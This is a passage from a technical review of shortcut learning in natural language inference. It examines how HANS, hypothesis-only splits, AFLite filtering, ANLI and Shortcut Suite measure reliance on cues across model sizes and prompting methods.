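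Zhou and colleagues trained several models ten times each and measured their consistency on many test sets, including the stress test that adds "and false is not true" and the SNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. They divided the deviation on each set by the same model's deviation on MNLI and adjusted for the number of items:

ratio = (deviation on the set / deviation on MNLI) × √(items in the set / items in MNLI)

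| Model | HANS | Added negation | SNLI items the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 11.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| BERT-large | 18.5 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 15.4 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 10.3 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| XLNet-base | 6.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| XLNet-large | 10.7 | 16.2 | 0.9 |

They attribute the high ratios mainly to items that a run tends to get right or wrong together. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and each run has a 50% chance of getting any given item right. If the items are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs is only 1.6 points, because chance successes and failures largely cancel out. If every run gets either all the items right or all of them wrong, it is 50 points. HANS is closer to the second case because its items come from 30 templates. The negation test adds the same phrase to every hypothesis, so a run is also likely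 to get its items right or wrong together. The SNLI items are more varied.

Scores on items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong are fairly stable across fine-tuning runs. On the MNLI version of these items, *Learning from others' mistakes* reports 76.7% for BERT-base, with a deviation of 0.5 points. A difference of two or three points between models is therefore more meaningful on these items than on HANS.

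The ratio of run-to-run variation on the negation test to that on MNLI was higher for the large model in all three families. This doesn't prove that large models handle negation less consistently, since the ratio also rises when MNLI accuracy becomes steadier. In Bhargava and colleagues' runs, BERT-large's deviation on MNLI was half that of BERT-base, which alone would double the ratio. BERT's ratio more than tripled from base to large, so steadier MNLI scores may not be the whole explanation. The variation in negation accuracy is probably modest. If RoBERTa-large's MNLI score varies by 0.1 or 0.2 points, a ratio of 12 means a deviation of one or two points on a test of similar size.

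These studies don't cover the six negation groups in MNLI, where the hardest group can have fewer than 100 test items. Their largest models have fewer than 400 million parameters, and the trends are too mixed to extend to fine-tuned models with billions of parameters. Mosbach and colleagues' repeated runs of larger OPT models don't isolate the effect of the seed, because the training examples also changed between runs. A prompted model has no fine-tuning seed, though its weights still come from a single pretraining run.

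## Hard subsets and filtered test sets

Models' scores on the items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong vary little between fine-tuning runs, but they depend on which classifier is used to select the items. Some selection methods also put particular models at a disadvantage, which can distort comparisons between model sizes.

### Splitting a test set into easy and hard parts

To make a hard subset, researchers train a hypothesis-only classifier and run it on the test set. The items it labels correctly form the easy subset, and the rest form the hard subset. Gururangan and colleagues did this with fastText, which correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI test items, so their hard subset contains about a third of the test set.

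The classifier's errors are an imperfect guide to which items lack cues. A weak classifier misses some cues, so items with those cues end up in the hard part, where a better model can still use the cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge this problem in their own split of MNLI, made with a word-based classifier that was 54.3% accurate. A strong classifier finds more cues, but it also removes items it got right through background knowledge or luck. Even random guessing would put a third of the items in the easy part.

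*HypoNLI* (Liu and colleagues) searched for the cues directly, keeping word patterns that occurred with one label more than 80% of the time in SNLI, or 70% in MNLI. An item is easy if every such pattern in its hypothesis points to the correct label, and hard if every one points to a wrong label. Items with mixed patterns, or none, are in neither subset. One hard item has a premise about a bare-chested man stuck in a toilet seat and the hypothesis "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." The correct label is entailment, but "no" suggests contradiction and "his way" suggests neutral.

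The paper lists 327 easy and 1,760 hard SNLI items. These numbers are probably swapped, since patterns that are right over 80% of the time should produce far more easy items than hard ones. If so, there are only 327 hard items, and the margin of error is about five points.

The table gives scores for both splits of SNLI and the pattern split of MNLI. The easy scores for the fastText split follow from the overall scores and the size of the hard subset.

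| Model | SNLI, all (%) | fastText split, easy / hard (%) | Pattern split, easy / hard (%) | MNLI pattern split, easy / hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5 | 92 / 69.3 | 97.2 / 58.9 | 92.7 / 54.4 |
| DAM | 85.8 | 93 / 72.0 | 97.8 / 62.1 | 92.0 / 55.1 |
| ESIM | 87.6 | 94 / 75.2 | 97.7 / 68.2 | 93.9 / 65.6 |
| BERT-base | 90.5 | 96 / 80.3 | 98.2 / 71.2 | 95.2 / 75.0 |
| XLNet-base | 90.9 | 96 / 80.7 | 98.0 / 73.6 | 96.3 / 78.2 |
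| RoBERTa-base | 91.7 | 96 / 82.7 | 98.9 / 75.8 | 96.5 / 81.4 |

The first three networks were not pretrained as language models. The gap between easy and hard items is smaller for the pretrained models, especially on MNLI, where it falls from 38 points for InferSent to 15 for RoBERTa. All three pretrained models are base-sized, so the smaller gap is evidence about pretraining, not size. The split also affects how much pretraining seems to help. BERT beats ESIM by 5 points on fastText's hard items but by only 3 on the pattern-based hard items, about the same as its lead on SNLI as a whole.

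Larger encoders do a little better on hard items. In *Adversarial NLI*, BERT scored 82.3% on fastText's hard items and RoBERTa 84.5%, apparently in their large versions, both about two points above the base models. BERT's gain was specific to the hard items, since its accuracy on all of SNLI was 90.4%, no higher than BERT-base's. But these models had also trained on other NLI datasets, which could explain the gains.

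Changing the training data can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues removed every SNLI training item that contained one of their strong patterns, about a third of the data. ESIM then scored 70.9% on the pattern-based hard items, nearly as high as BERT-base. When they removed the same number of items at random, it scored 67.9%. The gap between easy and hard items shrank by 8 points, but 5 of those points came from lower accuracy on the easy items.

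OLMo 3 32B, a much larger model that was not fine-tuned on MNLI, also shows a gap. On Talman and Chatzikyriakidis' split, it got 93.6% of the easy items right and 87.4% of the hard ones. It may have learned the cues in pretraining, or the hard items may be harder for other reasons.

### How AFLite filters a dataset

Both splits look only at the hypothesis. AFLite, a filtering method that Le Bras and colleagues tested on several datasets, looks for anything that makes an item predictable. For SNLI it works as follows:

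1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random 10% of the training data, then set that data aside. Use the model to turn each remaining pair of sentences into a vector, its features.
2. Draw 50,000 items at random, train a linear classifier on their features, and use it to label all the other items. Do this 64 times with different random draws.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were correct. Only classifiers that did not train on the item count.
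4. Remove the 10,000 items with the highest scores, leaving any that score below 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining items, until fewer than 10,000 items reach 0.75 or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

In the first round, a typical item is left out of the training sample about 58 times. If the classifiers label it correctly in 50 of those, its score is 50/58, or 0.86, and it is a candidate for removal.

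Running AFLite on SNLI cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000. Le Bras and colleagues also built versions with features from BERT-large and from ESIM, then trained and tested models on each version:

| Model | Original SNLI (%) | Filtered with ESIM (%) | Filtered with BERT (%) | Filtered with RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ELMo word vectors | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
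| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| BERT, hypothesis only | 71.5 | 52.3 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa's accuracy fell 30 points, from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set accounts for only about 4 of those points, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 random items. On MNLI, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.2%.

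Filtering did not remove all the information about labels from the hypotheses, since a hypothesis-only RoBERTa still scored 48.5%. Part of that score may come from an uneven mix of labels, as the filtered data has many more neutral items than contradictions.

RoBERTa's 30-point drop can't all be attributed to cues, because AFLite can also remove items that are predictable through correct inference. Its features come from a model that saw both sentences and had learned the task. One removed item pairs a premise about a man smiling behind a food stand with the hypothesis "A man smiles", which is a straightforward entailment. Another pairs a dog catching a treat with "The cat is not catching a treat", labelled contradiction, where the negation does look like a cue. AFLite doesn't distinguish between these two cases. Le Bras and colleagues accept that it may remove genuinely easy items, and the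 10-point drop in human accuracy supports this.

### Why filtering is hardest on the model that did it

A test set made from one model's errors is unfair to that model. Suppose that a large model gets 80 of 1,000 items wrong and a small one gets 150 wrong, with 50 errors in common:

| Invented test set | Items | Large model (%) | Small model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,000 | 92 | 85 |
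| Only the large model's errors | 80 | 0 | 38 |
| Only the small model's errors | 150 | 67 | 0 |

Either model can score higher, depending on which model's errors make up the test. AFLite is less extreme because it uses simple classifiers on features from a partly trained model, but it has the same bias. RoBERTa's lead over BERT was 1.3 points on the original SNLI, 4.2 after filtering with ESIM, 9.6 after filtering with BERT's features, and 5.6 after filtering with RoBERTa's own.

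In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 18 pretrained models with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on ordinary data and filtered only the test items, using each model's features in turn. Apart from the weakest models, which were already near the bottom of the ranking, nearly every model dropped several places when the test items were filtered using its own features, and none rose.

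Stronger filters also made the rankings unstable. When the filter used features from a large version of DeBERTa, no model got more than 45% of the remaining MNLI items right, although most had scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. With all the scores between 35% and 45%, a few items can change the order.

The weakest models, including BERT-base, did slightly better on MNLI and SNLI as the filtering model became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models follow simple heuristics and so fail on counterexamples. A strong model labels many of those counterexamples correctly, and the filter then discards them. If so, filtering with a large model removes the items that would show larger models relying less on cues.

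### Disputed labels in the hard part

Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters left more items on which the original annotators had disagreed. Wrong labels are hard to predict, so mislabelled items often survive filtering. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 items have wrong labels, and a filter removes 800 of the correctly labelled items but only 5 of the mislabelled ones. Wrong labels then make up 25 of the remaining 195 items, or 13% instead of 3%, and a model that judged every item correctly would score 87%.

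Some examples that remain after AFLite filtering have debatable labels. In one, the premise describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech" is labeled neutral, though many readers would call it an entailment.

Disputed labels can change the apparent effect of model size. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on MNLI items that had each been relabelled by 100 people. These items are harder than MNLI in general, and the majority's label differed from the original for 32% of them.

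| Llama 3.1 model | Original labels (%) | Majority labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 49.5 | 51.0 |
| 70 billion | 57.7 | 67.5 |
| 405 billion | 64.0 | 69.7 |

With the new labels, the largest model's lead over the middle model shrank from 6 points to 2, while the middle model's lead over the smallest grew from 8 to 17. Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of the largest model's errors on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one.

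### One model, several verdicts

Even without any filtering, a model can look robust on one test and poor on another. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on SNLI and tested it on the three parts of HANS, the template-built set of pairs with high word overlap. These are averages over five seeds for the non-entailed pairs:

| Training data | Lexical overlap (%) | Subsequence (%) | Constituent (%) |
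|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI, 550,000 items | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| 182,000 random items | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| 182,000 items chosen by AFLite | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

The third column suggests that a large pretrained model trained on all of SNLI nearly always relies on word overlap, although a researcher could conclude from the first column that the same model no longer does.

The last row is better evidence for AFLite than the lower test scores are. RoBERTa-large did better on all three parts after training on the filtered third of the data, so it learned something from the filtered items that it did not learn from random ones. It still got about three-fifths of the constituent pairs wrong, and its scores on that part had a standard deviation of 15 points across seeds.

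### Items written to fool a model

*Adversarial NLI* introduces ANLI, a dataset of new items that people wrote to fool a model, rather than items filtered from an older dataset. A worker receives a passage and a target label, writes a hypothesis, and sees the model's prediction. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, and a third settles any disagreement. The test sets contain only items that the model got wrong and whose labels the checkers confirmed.

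In the first round, the workers tried to fool BERT-large. In the second and third, they tried to fool groups of RoBERTa models whose training data also included the earlier rounds. According to one passage, melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" contradicts it, but the model labeled the pair as entailment.

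ANLI has the same bias as filtered sets. After training on identical data, including all three rounds, the encoders scored:

| Model | Round 1, against BERT (%) | Round 2, against RoBERTa (%) | Round 3, against RoBERTa (%) | MNLI, matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on the round written to fool BERT, but by less than one point on the rounds written to fool RoBERTa, where XLNet beat both. On those rounds, RoBERTa scored only about two points higher with both sentences than with the hypothesis alone. This small gap doesn't show that RoBERTa ignored the premises, because the workers had kept only items on which similar models misclassified the pair.

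Later decoders were not the workers' targets, which makes ANLI a fairer test among them. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues found that accuracy on the third round rose with size in the Llama and Mistral families, but no model exceeded 70%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report these averages over the three rounds for November 2026:

| Model | MNLI (%) | ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 |
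| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 77.9 |

The two OLMo models, which share their training data, differ by half a point on MNLI and by ten points on ANLI, so size clearly helps with the ANLI items. Other factors matter too, since Qwen3.8-27B scores 20 points higher than Muse Glimmer, which is a similar size but tends to favour one answer. Grok 4.7's scores come from the first 400 items of each task.

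This progress is only weak evidence that larger models rely less on cues. An expert annotated 500 development items per round and found that 58% required reasoning or outside facts and 27% involved numbers or quantities. A larger model may score higher because it has learned more facts and calculates better, even if the word "never" affects its predictions exactly as it affects a smaller model's. The results of the hypothesis-only classifiers trained on ANLI also show that the dataset contains some cues.

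### Whether unfamiliar test sets detect shortcuts at all

HANS and ANLI are out-of-distribution tests, meaning their items come from a different source than the training data. Researchers often take a high score on such a test as a sign that a model doesn't use shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption for models that answer questions by selecting words from a passage.

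They ranked models trained on one dataset, SQuAD, in two ways. One ranking used accuracy on five other datasets. The other used reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance, they split SQuAD's own test items by whether the shortcut gives the right answer and calculated the relative drop in accuracy between the two parts. They then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

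τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

| Test set | τ with the average shortcut ranking |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (same source as the training data) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

TriviaQA results ordered about 90% of pairs of models the same way as the shortcut ranking, but NaturalQuestions results did so for only about 55%, which is close to chance. Results on ordinary SQuAD items matched the shortcut ranking better than results on two of the five unfamiliar datasets. Choosing the top model on some of these datasets could mean choosing one that depends 23% more on shortcuts.

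Datasets share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on TriviaQA or SearchQA, it relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD did. A test can also detect one shortcut and miss another. For example, TriviaQA's τ was 0.78 for closeness to question words but 0.29 for answer length.

Like all comparisons of easy and hard subsets, this measure of reliance has a weakness, because items that a shortcut can't solve may also be harder for other reasons. Štefánik and colleagues did not extend the study to NLI, where they could find only three documented shortcuts, the ones in HANS. So nobody has shown whether ANLI or any similar set ranks NLI models by their use of negation or hypothesis-only cues.

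### What a fair comparison of sizes requires

Researchers should not choose test items because a model in the comparison, or a closely related model, gets them wrong. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a set's difficulty by the performance of the model that helped to build it. Filtering with several unrelated models would spread the disadvantage among them, but it would still favour items with disputed labels. Several people should therefore label each item without seeing any model's answer, and researchers should report results separately for items on which the labellers disagree.

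The test set also needs items on which the cue gives the right answer, matched in length, vocabulary and type of inference with items on which it gives the wrong one. Otherwise, a larger model's higher accuracy on the items where the cue is wrong may only reflect better comprehension overall. The relevant figure for each model is its HEUR score, which is its accuracy on items where the cue is right minus its accuracy on items where the cue is wrong. The effect of size is the difference between the larger and smaller models' HEUR scores.

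The items where the cue agrees with the label should not be so easy that both models score near 100%, and the items where it opposes the label should not be so hard that both score near chance. Otherwise, the gap between the two groups can change for reasons unrelated to the cue. Each cue also needs its own items, because a result for word overlap is weak evidence of how a model handles "nobody".

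Testing models on altered items that keep the cues helps to separate the effect of those cues from general fragility. Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, argue that low scores on earlier diagnostic sets can't be attributed entirely to poor generalisation, because those sets changed too many things at once, such as grammar and word overlap. They replaced a word that occurs in both sentences of an item, such as "girl", with another that language models consider at least as likely in that position. This keeps the reasoning, sentence length and word overlap the same. Models did almost as well on single variants as on the original items, but they often failed to get most variants of the same item right. Drops on a diagnostic set should be compared with this kind of inconsistency. Unlike filtering, this method did not disadvantage models related to the ones that supplied the words.

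Finally, the set has to be large. If accuracies are around 80%, each group has 1,000 independent items, and the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between two HEUR scores is about 2.5 points. With 327 items in each group, it is about 4.4 points, so a difference of less than nine points could easily be due to chance.

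## Shortcut tests on prompted language models

Unlike a fine-tuned model, a prompted model can learn a cue only from its earlier training or from the examples in the prompt, for instance if every example with a certain word has the same label. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, call shortcuts from earlier training "instinctive" and those from the examples "acquired".

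Some errors come from a model's bias toward one answer word rather than from any cue in the sentences. For example, a model might give "True" a probability of 90% for entailed pairs and 60% for non-entailed ones. It would then answer "True" every time and score 50% on a balanced test, even though a threshold of 75% would separate the pairs perfectly. A model that scores near 50% on HANS can therefore still distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs.

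### Megatron-Turing NLG on HANS

One of the largest early tests of a prompted model on HANS was by Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*. Their decoder had 530 billion parameters, about 350 times as many as the version of GPT-2 they used for comparison. They turned each HANS pair into a question with the answer "True" or "False":

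| Examples in the prompt | GPT-2, 1.5 billion (%) | Megatron-Turing, 530 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 51.6 |
| One | 49.9 | 60.0 |
| Several | 49.8 | 73.2 |

The larger model did no better than GPT-2 without examples, but it improved when given them, while GPT-2 stayed at chance. The two models also had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Smith and colleagues also tested Megatron-Turing at several points in its training, up to 270 billion tokens (word pieces), which makes the effect of pretraining easier to isolate. Accuracy rose with more pretraining. Most of the earlier versions did best with two examples, and only the most fully trained one benefited from many more.

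Part of the gain from examples had little to do with grammar. The first two examples raised the model's average probability of answering either "True" or "False" from 70% to 100% and reduced its strong preference for one of those answers. Accuracy with two examples was 70.2%, but it rose to 73% when both were entailments. The best result, 78.6%, required more examples and a shifted decision threshold. It was still slightly below the 80% to 82% that Bhargava and colleagues got by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters, on MNLI.

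In the main experiments, the examples in the prompt never used the same type of sentence as the test item. When Smith and colleagues dropped this restriction, accuracy rose substantially with the number of examples. They concluded that prompted models can still learn too narrowly from a small set of examples.

They also report accuracy for each of the 30 HANS templates, using 32 examples and a correction for the model's preferred answer. Averaging these within each part of HANS gives:

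| Part of HANS | Entailed pairs right (%) | Non-entailed pairs right (%) | Pairs answered "entailment" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 63.8 | 97.5 | 33 |
| Subsequence | 84.0 | 60.9 | 62 |
| Constituent | 76.1 | 70.3 | 53 |

Half the pairs in each part are entailed, so a model that ignored surface similarity should answer "entailment" about equally often in all three. Megatron-Turing gave that answer nearly twice as often for subsequences, where the hypothesis copies an unbroken run of words from the premise, as for lexical overlap, where the words are rearranged. It got 97.5% of subject-object swaps right, but only 26.2% of pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary". The correction removed the model's overall preference for one answer, but the model still favored "entailment" when the hypothesis was copied from the premise.

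### Rules planted in the prompt

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested cues that a model can only learn from the prompt. A typical prompt contained four labelled reviews, and every review with a chosen label, such as positive, ended with a planted word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same ending to test reviews with the opposite label. A model that had learned to connect the ending with the chosen label would get these wrong.

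They used sentiment classification and offensive-language detection, and left out NLI because prompted models did poorly on it. That concern was reasonable at the time. Megatron-Turing scored 39.7% on the second round of ANLI with one example in the prompt, where chance is 33.3%.

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models were more likely to use the planted rule. The results below are for the OPT family, averaged over four classification datasets. The last column covers a separate task, extracting a detail from a text, such as a film's director. In that task, a planted marker surrounded the right answer in the examples but surrounded other words at test time.

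| OPT model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Drop with planted word (points) | Drop with planted sentence (points) | Drop in extraction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 | 9.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 | 8.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 | 4.4 |
| 13 billion | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 | 5.5 |

The largest model followed the planted word much more than the others, but the trend is otherwise weak. With the planted sentence, all four models lost about the same amount. In extraction, the two larger models lost less than the two smaller ones, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

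The GPT-2 results show a larger gap between model sizes. The planted word lowered accuracy by an average of 1 point for the base version and 34 points for the large version. But the base version was already near chance without the word, at 50% to 52% on these two-way tasks, so its accuracy had little room to fall. An extra word has little effect on the accuracy of a model that gives nearly every review the same label.

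The drops seem to come from the planted rule. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when only the examples contained the ending, and it changed by less than 4 when only the test reviews did. The models also learned the rule from few examples. Planting the ending in one of eight examples lowered accuracy more than planting it in four.

Even a clear size trend here would be weak evidence about how models use cues such as "never" in NLI. The prompt is the model's main evidence about what the user wants, and in these prompts the ending predicts the label perfectly. A model that follows the ending is partly succeeding at learning from examples, and Song and colleagues cite research in which larger models were better at learning new links between inputs and labels. Models pick up dataset artifacts in earlier training, so these can affect an answer even when the prompt has no examples.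 "Never" also changes what a sentence means, whereas the ending "This is a shortcut." has no bearing on whether a review is positive.

Examples can mislead a model without any planted text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 test called hindsight neglect, in which a model judges whether a bet was worth taking. The right answer depends on the bet's expected value, but in the prompt's examples the good bets also win. Like the planted endings, these examples fit two rules equally well, since a model could judge a bet by its expected value or by its outcome. In the test questions, a good bet loses or a bad one wins. Small models scored near chance, and models trained with more than about 10²² computing operations scored below it because they followed the outcome.

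### Shortcut Suite and the claim about size

Shortcut Suite, the test set by Yuan and colleagues, examines NLI cues more directly. It starts from 3,000 MNLI items with balanced labels. For its negation test, it adds a phrase picked at random from a set of six, such as "and no square is a circle", to the end of each hypothesis. This extends the original stress test by Naik and colleagues, which always used the same phrase. Other parts repeat phrases that contain no negation, rewrite premises in a Biblical style or use 3,000 pairs from each part of HANS.

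Of the six phrases, "and history never change" isn't a necessary truth, and "and nothing comes from nothing" is at least debatable. If the premise supports the original hypothesis but doesn't mention history, "neutral" is a defensible answer to the hypothesis with the phrase added. About 11% of the items were originally entailments and contain one of these two phrases, so they could account for some errors but not for a 30-point drop.

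Yuan and colleagues used four kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, an instruction with three MNLI examples, and a step-by-step version of each, in which the model is asked to write out its analysis before answering. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, ChatGLM3 6B, Mistral 7B and three sizes of LLaMA-2, with two sizes of LLaMA-3 in an appendix. They report that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, except with step-by-step prompts.

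The LLaMA models provide the best check on this claim, since each family covers more than one size. These are the results on the negation test with a plain instruction. The retained share is the part of the model's above-chance accuracy that survives the added phrase:

| Model | Ordinary MNLI (%) | With added negation (%) | Retained share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 42.1 | 37.7 | 50 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 54.3 | 54.6 | 101 |
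| LLaMA-2 70B | 57.7 | 52.4 | 78 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 62.2 | 51.6 | 63 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 74.5 | 59.7 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4 | 38.1 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7 | 39.8 | 28 |
| Gemini Pro | 76.2 | 53.1 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 54.3 | 40 |

There is no steady trend with size. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model lost slightly more points than the 7-billion-parameter one (5.3 compared with 4.4), but the smaller model started only about 9 points above chance, and its retained share has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The two LLaMA-3 sizes retained almost the same share.

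GPT-4 lost 31 points, far more than any LLaMA model, yet its retained share is higher than those of GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. Its size isn't public and its training differs from the other models', so it can't be treated as a larger model in the LLaMA series. Negation itself seems to affect GPT-4 more than the LLaMA-2 models. GPT-4's accuracy was 13 points lower with the negated phrases than with the repeated phrases that had no negation, while the gap for each LLaMA-2 model was less than two points. The comparison is rough because the repeated phrases were longer and sometimes appeared in the premise.

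A retained share of 101% doesn't prove that LLaMA-2 13B ignored the added negation. Yuan and colleagues found that both it and GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often on the negation test. LLaMA-2 13B had favoured "entailment" on ordinary items, so some of its new contradiction answers probably replaced mistakes, offsetting the correct answers it lost. The cue's influence therefore shows in the label counts but not in the accuracy.

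The same paper also tests negation in sentiment classification, where larger LLaMA-2 models clearly did better. The added phrases lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 76.1% at 7 billion parameters, from 87.4% to 83.3% at 13 billion and from 87.8% to 87.1% at 70 billion. Since chance is 50%, the models kept 77%, 89% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy. All three were well above chance before the phrases were added, so this test is a better comparison of sizes than the NLI test, although it doesn't require comparing two sentences.

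### How a preference for "entailment" lowers HANS scores

The HANS results seem to offer the strongest support for the claim about size. In the subsequence part, LLaMA-2 13B got only 6.0% of the non-entailed pairs right, compared with 46.4% for the 7-billion model. But it also got 99.7% of the entailed pairs right, because it answered "entailment" about 97% of the time. The share of such answers follows from the two accuracies:

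share answered "entailment" = [entailed accuracy + (100 − non-entailed accuracy)] / 2

Averaging over both halves of all three parts shows how well each model told the pairs apart:

| Model | Entailed pairs right (%) | Non-entailed pairs right (%) | All pairs right (%) | All pairs right, step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 53.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 98.2 | 16.3 | 57.3 | 56.5 |
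| LLaMA-2 70B | 68.8 | 43.1 | 56.0 | 59.3 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 83.9 | 59.2 | 71.5 | 69.4 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 92.6 | 49.3 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 90.6 |

With a plain instruction, overall accuracy hardly depended on size in either LLaMA family. LLaMA-3 70B got fewer non-entailed pairs right than the 8-billion model, but enough more entailed pairs right to offset this. Accuracy fell with size in some parts of HANS, but those parts differed between the two families. In the constituent part, LLaMA-3's accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs together fell from 59.6% at 8 billion parameters to 47.5% at 70 billion, while LLaMA-2's rose from 43.0% at 7 billion to 56.4% at 70 billion. In the lexical-overlap part, LLaMA-2's accuracy fell from 70.6% at 13 billion to 53.8% at 70 billion, while LLaMA-3's rose from 86.8% to 95.6%.

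A model may favour "entailment" on HANS because the sentences share words, or it may favour that answer for any pair of sentences. HANS can't separate these explanations because every pair has full word overlap, but results on ordinary MNLI items sometimes can. With three examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3 answered "entailment" to every HANS pair. It scored 35.6% on MNLI, barely above chance, so it may have given that answer to almost everything. Its HANS score therefore doesn't show that it uses an overlap heuristic.

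LLaMA-2 70B, given the same kind of prompt, answered "entailment" to 99% of HANS pairs but scored 57.8% on MNLI. Always answering "entailment" would be right on only a third of MNLI items, so the model must have chosen another label for at least 24% of them. The words shared by the two sentences in each HANS pair are the most likely reason it answered "entailment" more often on HANS, but the short, simple sentences could also have contributed.

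The three MNLI examples made GPT-3.5 favour "entailment" too. In the lexical-overlap part, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 38.7% on non-entailed pairs and rose from 69.5% to 93.3% on entailed ones. Yuan and colleagues also tried examples taken from the shortcut tests themselves, and concluded that these were still worse than no examples. Their HANS results contradict this conclusion. Over all six groups of pairs, GPT-3.5 averaged 63% without examples, 59% with MNLI examples and 72% with examples from the tests. This agrees with the Megatron-Turing result, where examples of the same sentence type helped.

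### What step-by-step prompting changes

Yuan and colleagues recommend step-by-step prompting to reduce reliance on shortcuts. In their most striking case, LLaMA-2 13B's accuracy on the non-entailed constituent pairs rose from 0.8% to 41.7%, but its accuracy on the entailed pairs fell from 95.9% to 53.9%. Accuracy across both sets of pairs went from 48.4% to 47.8%, so the model stopped favouring "entailment" without getting better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

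Step-by-step prompting raised overall HANS accuracy by 3 to 4 points in the two 70-billion-parameter LLaMA models but slightly lowered it in the smaller ones. GPT-4's average didn't change, because a gain of 14 points on the non-entailed constituent pairs offset a loss of 12 on the non-entailed subsequence pairs.

On the negation test, the retained shares were:

| Model | Plain instruction (%) | Three examples (%) | Step by step (%) | Step by step with examples (%) |
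|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 50 | 53 | 71 | 57 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 101 | 66 | 69 | 52 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 78 | 49 | 86 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | 40 | 32 | 52 | 68 |

GPT-4 held up best against added negation when it wrote out its reasoning and had worked examples to follow, reaching 67.3% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for a plain instruction. Of the three LLaMA-2 sizes, the 70-billion-parameter model retained the most accuracy with either step-by-step prompt, but the 7- and 13-billion models were close together and in no consistent order relative to the plain prompts.

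Models can also repeat the shortcut in their written reasoning. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini Pro wrote that the hypothesis "simply restates the same idea", namely that the professor recommended the banker. Another model reasoned that if a judge knew that the lawyer thanked the actor, the judge must know the lawyer.

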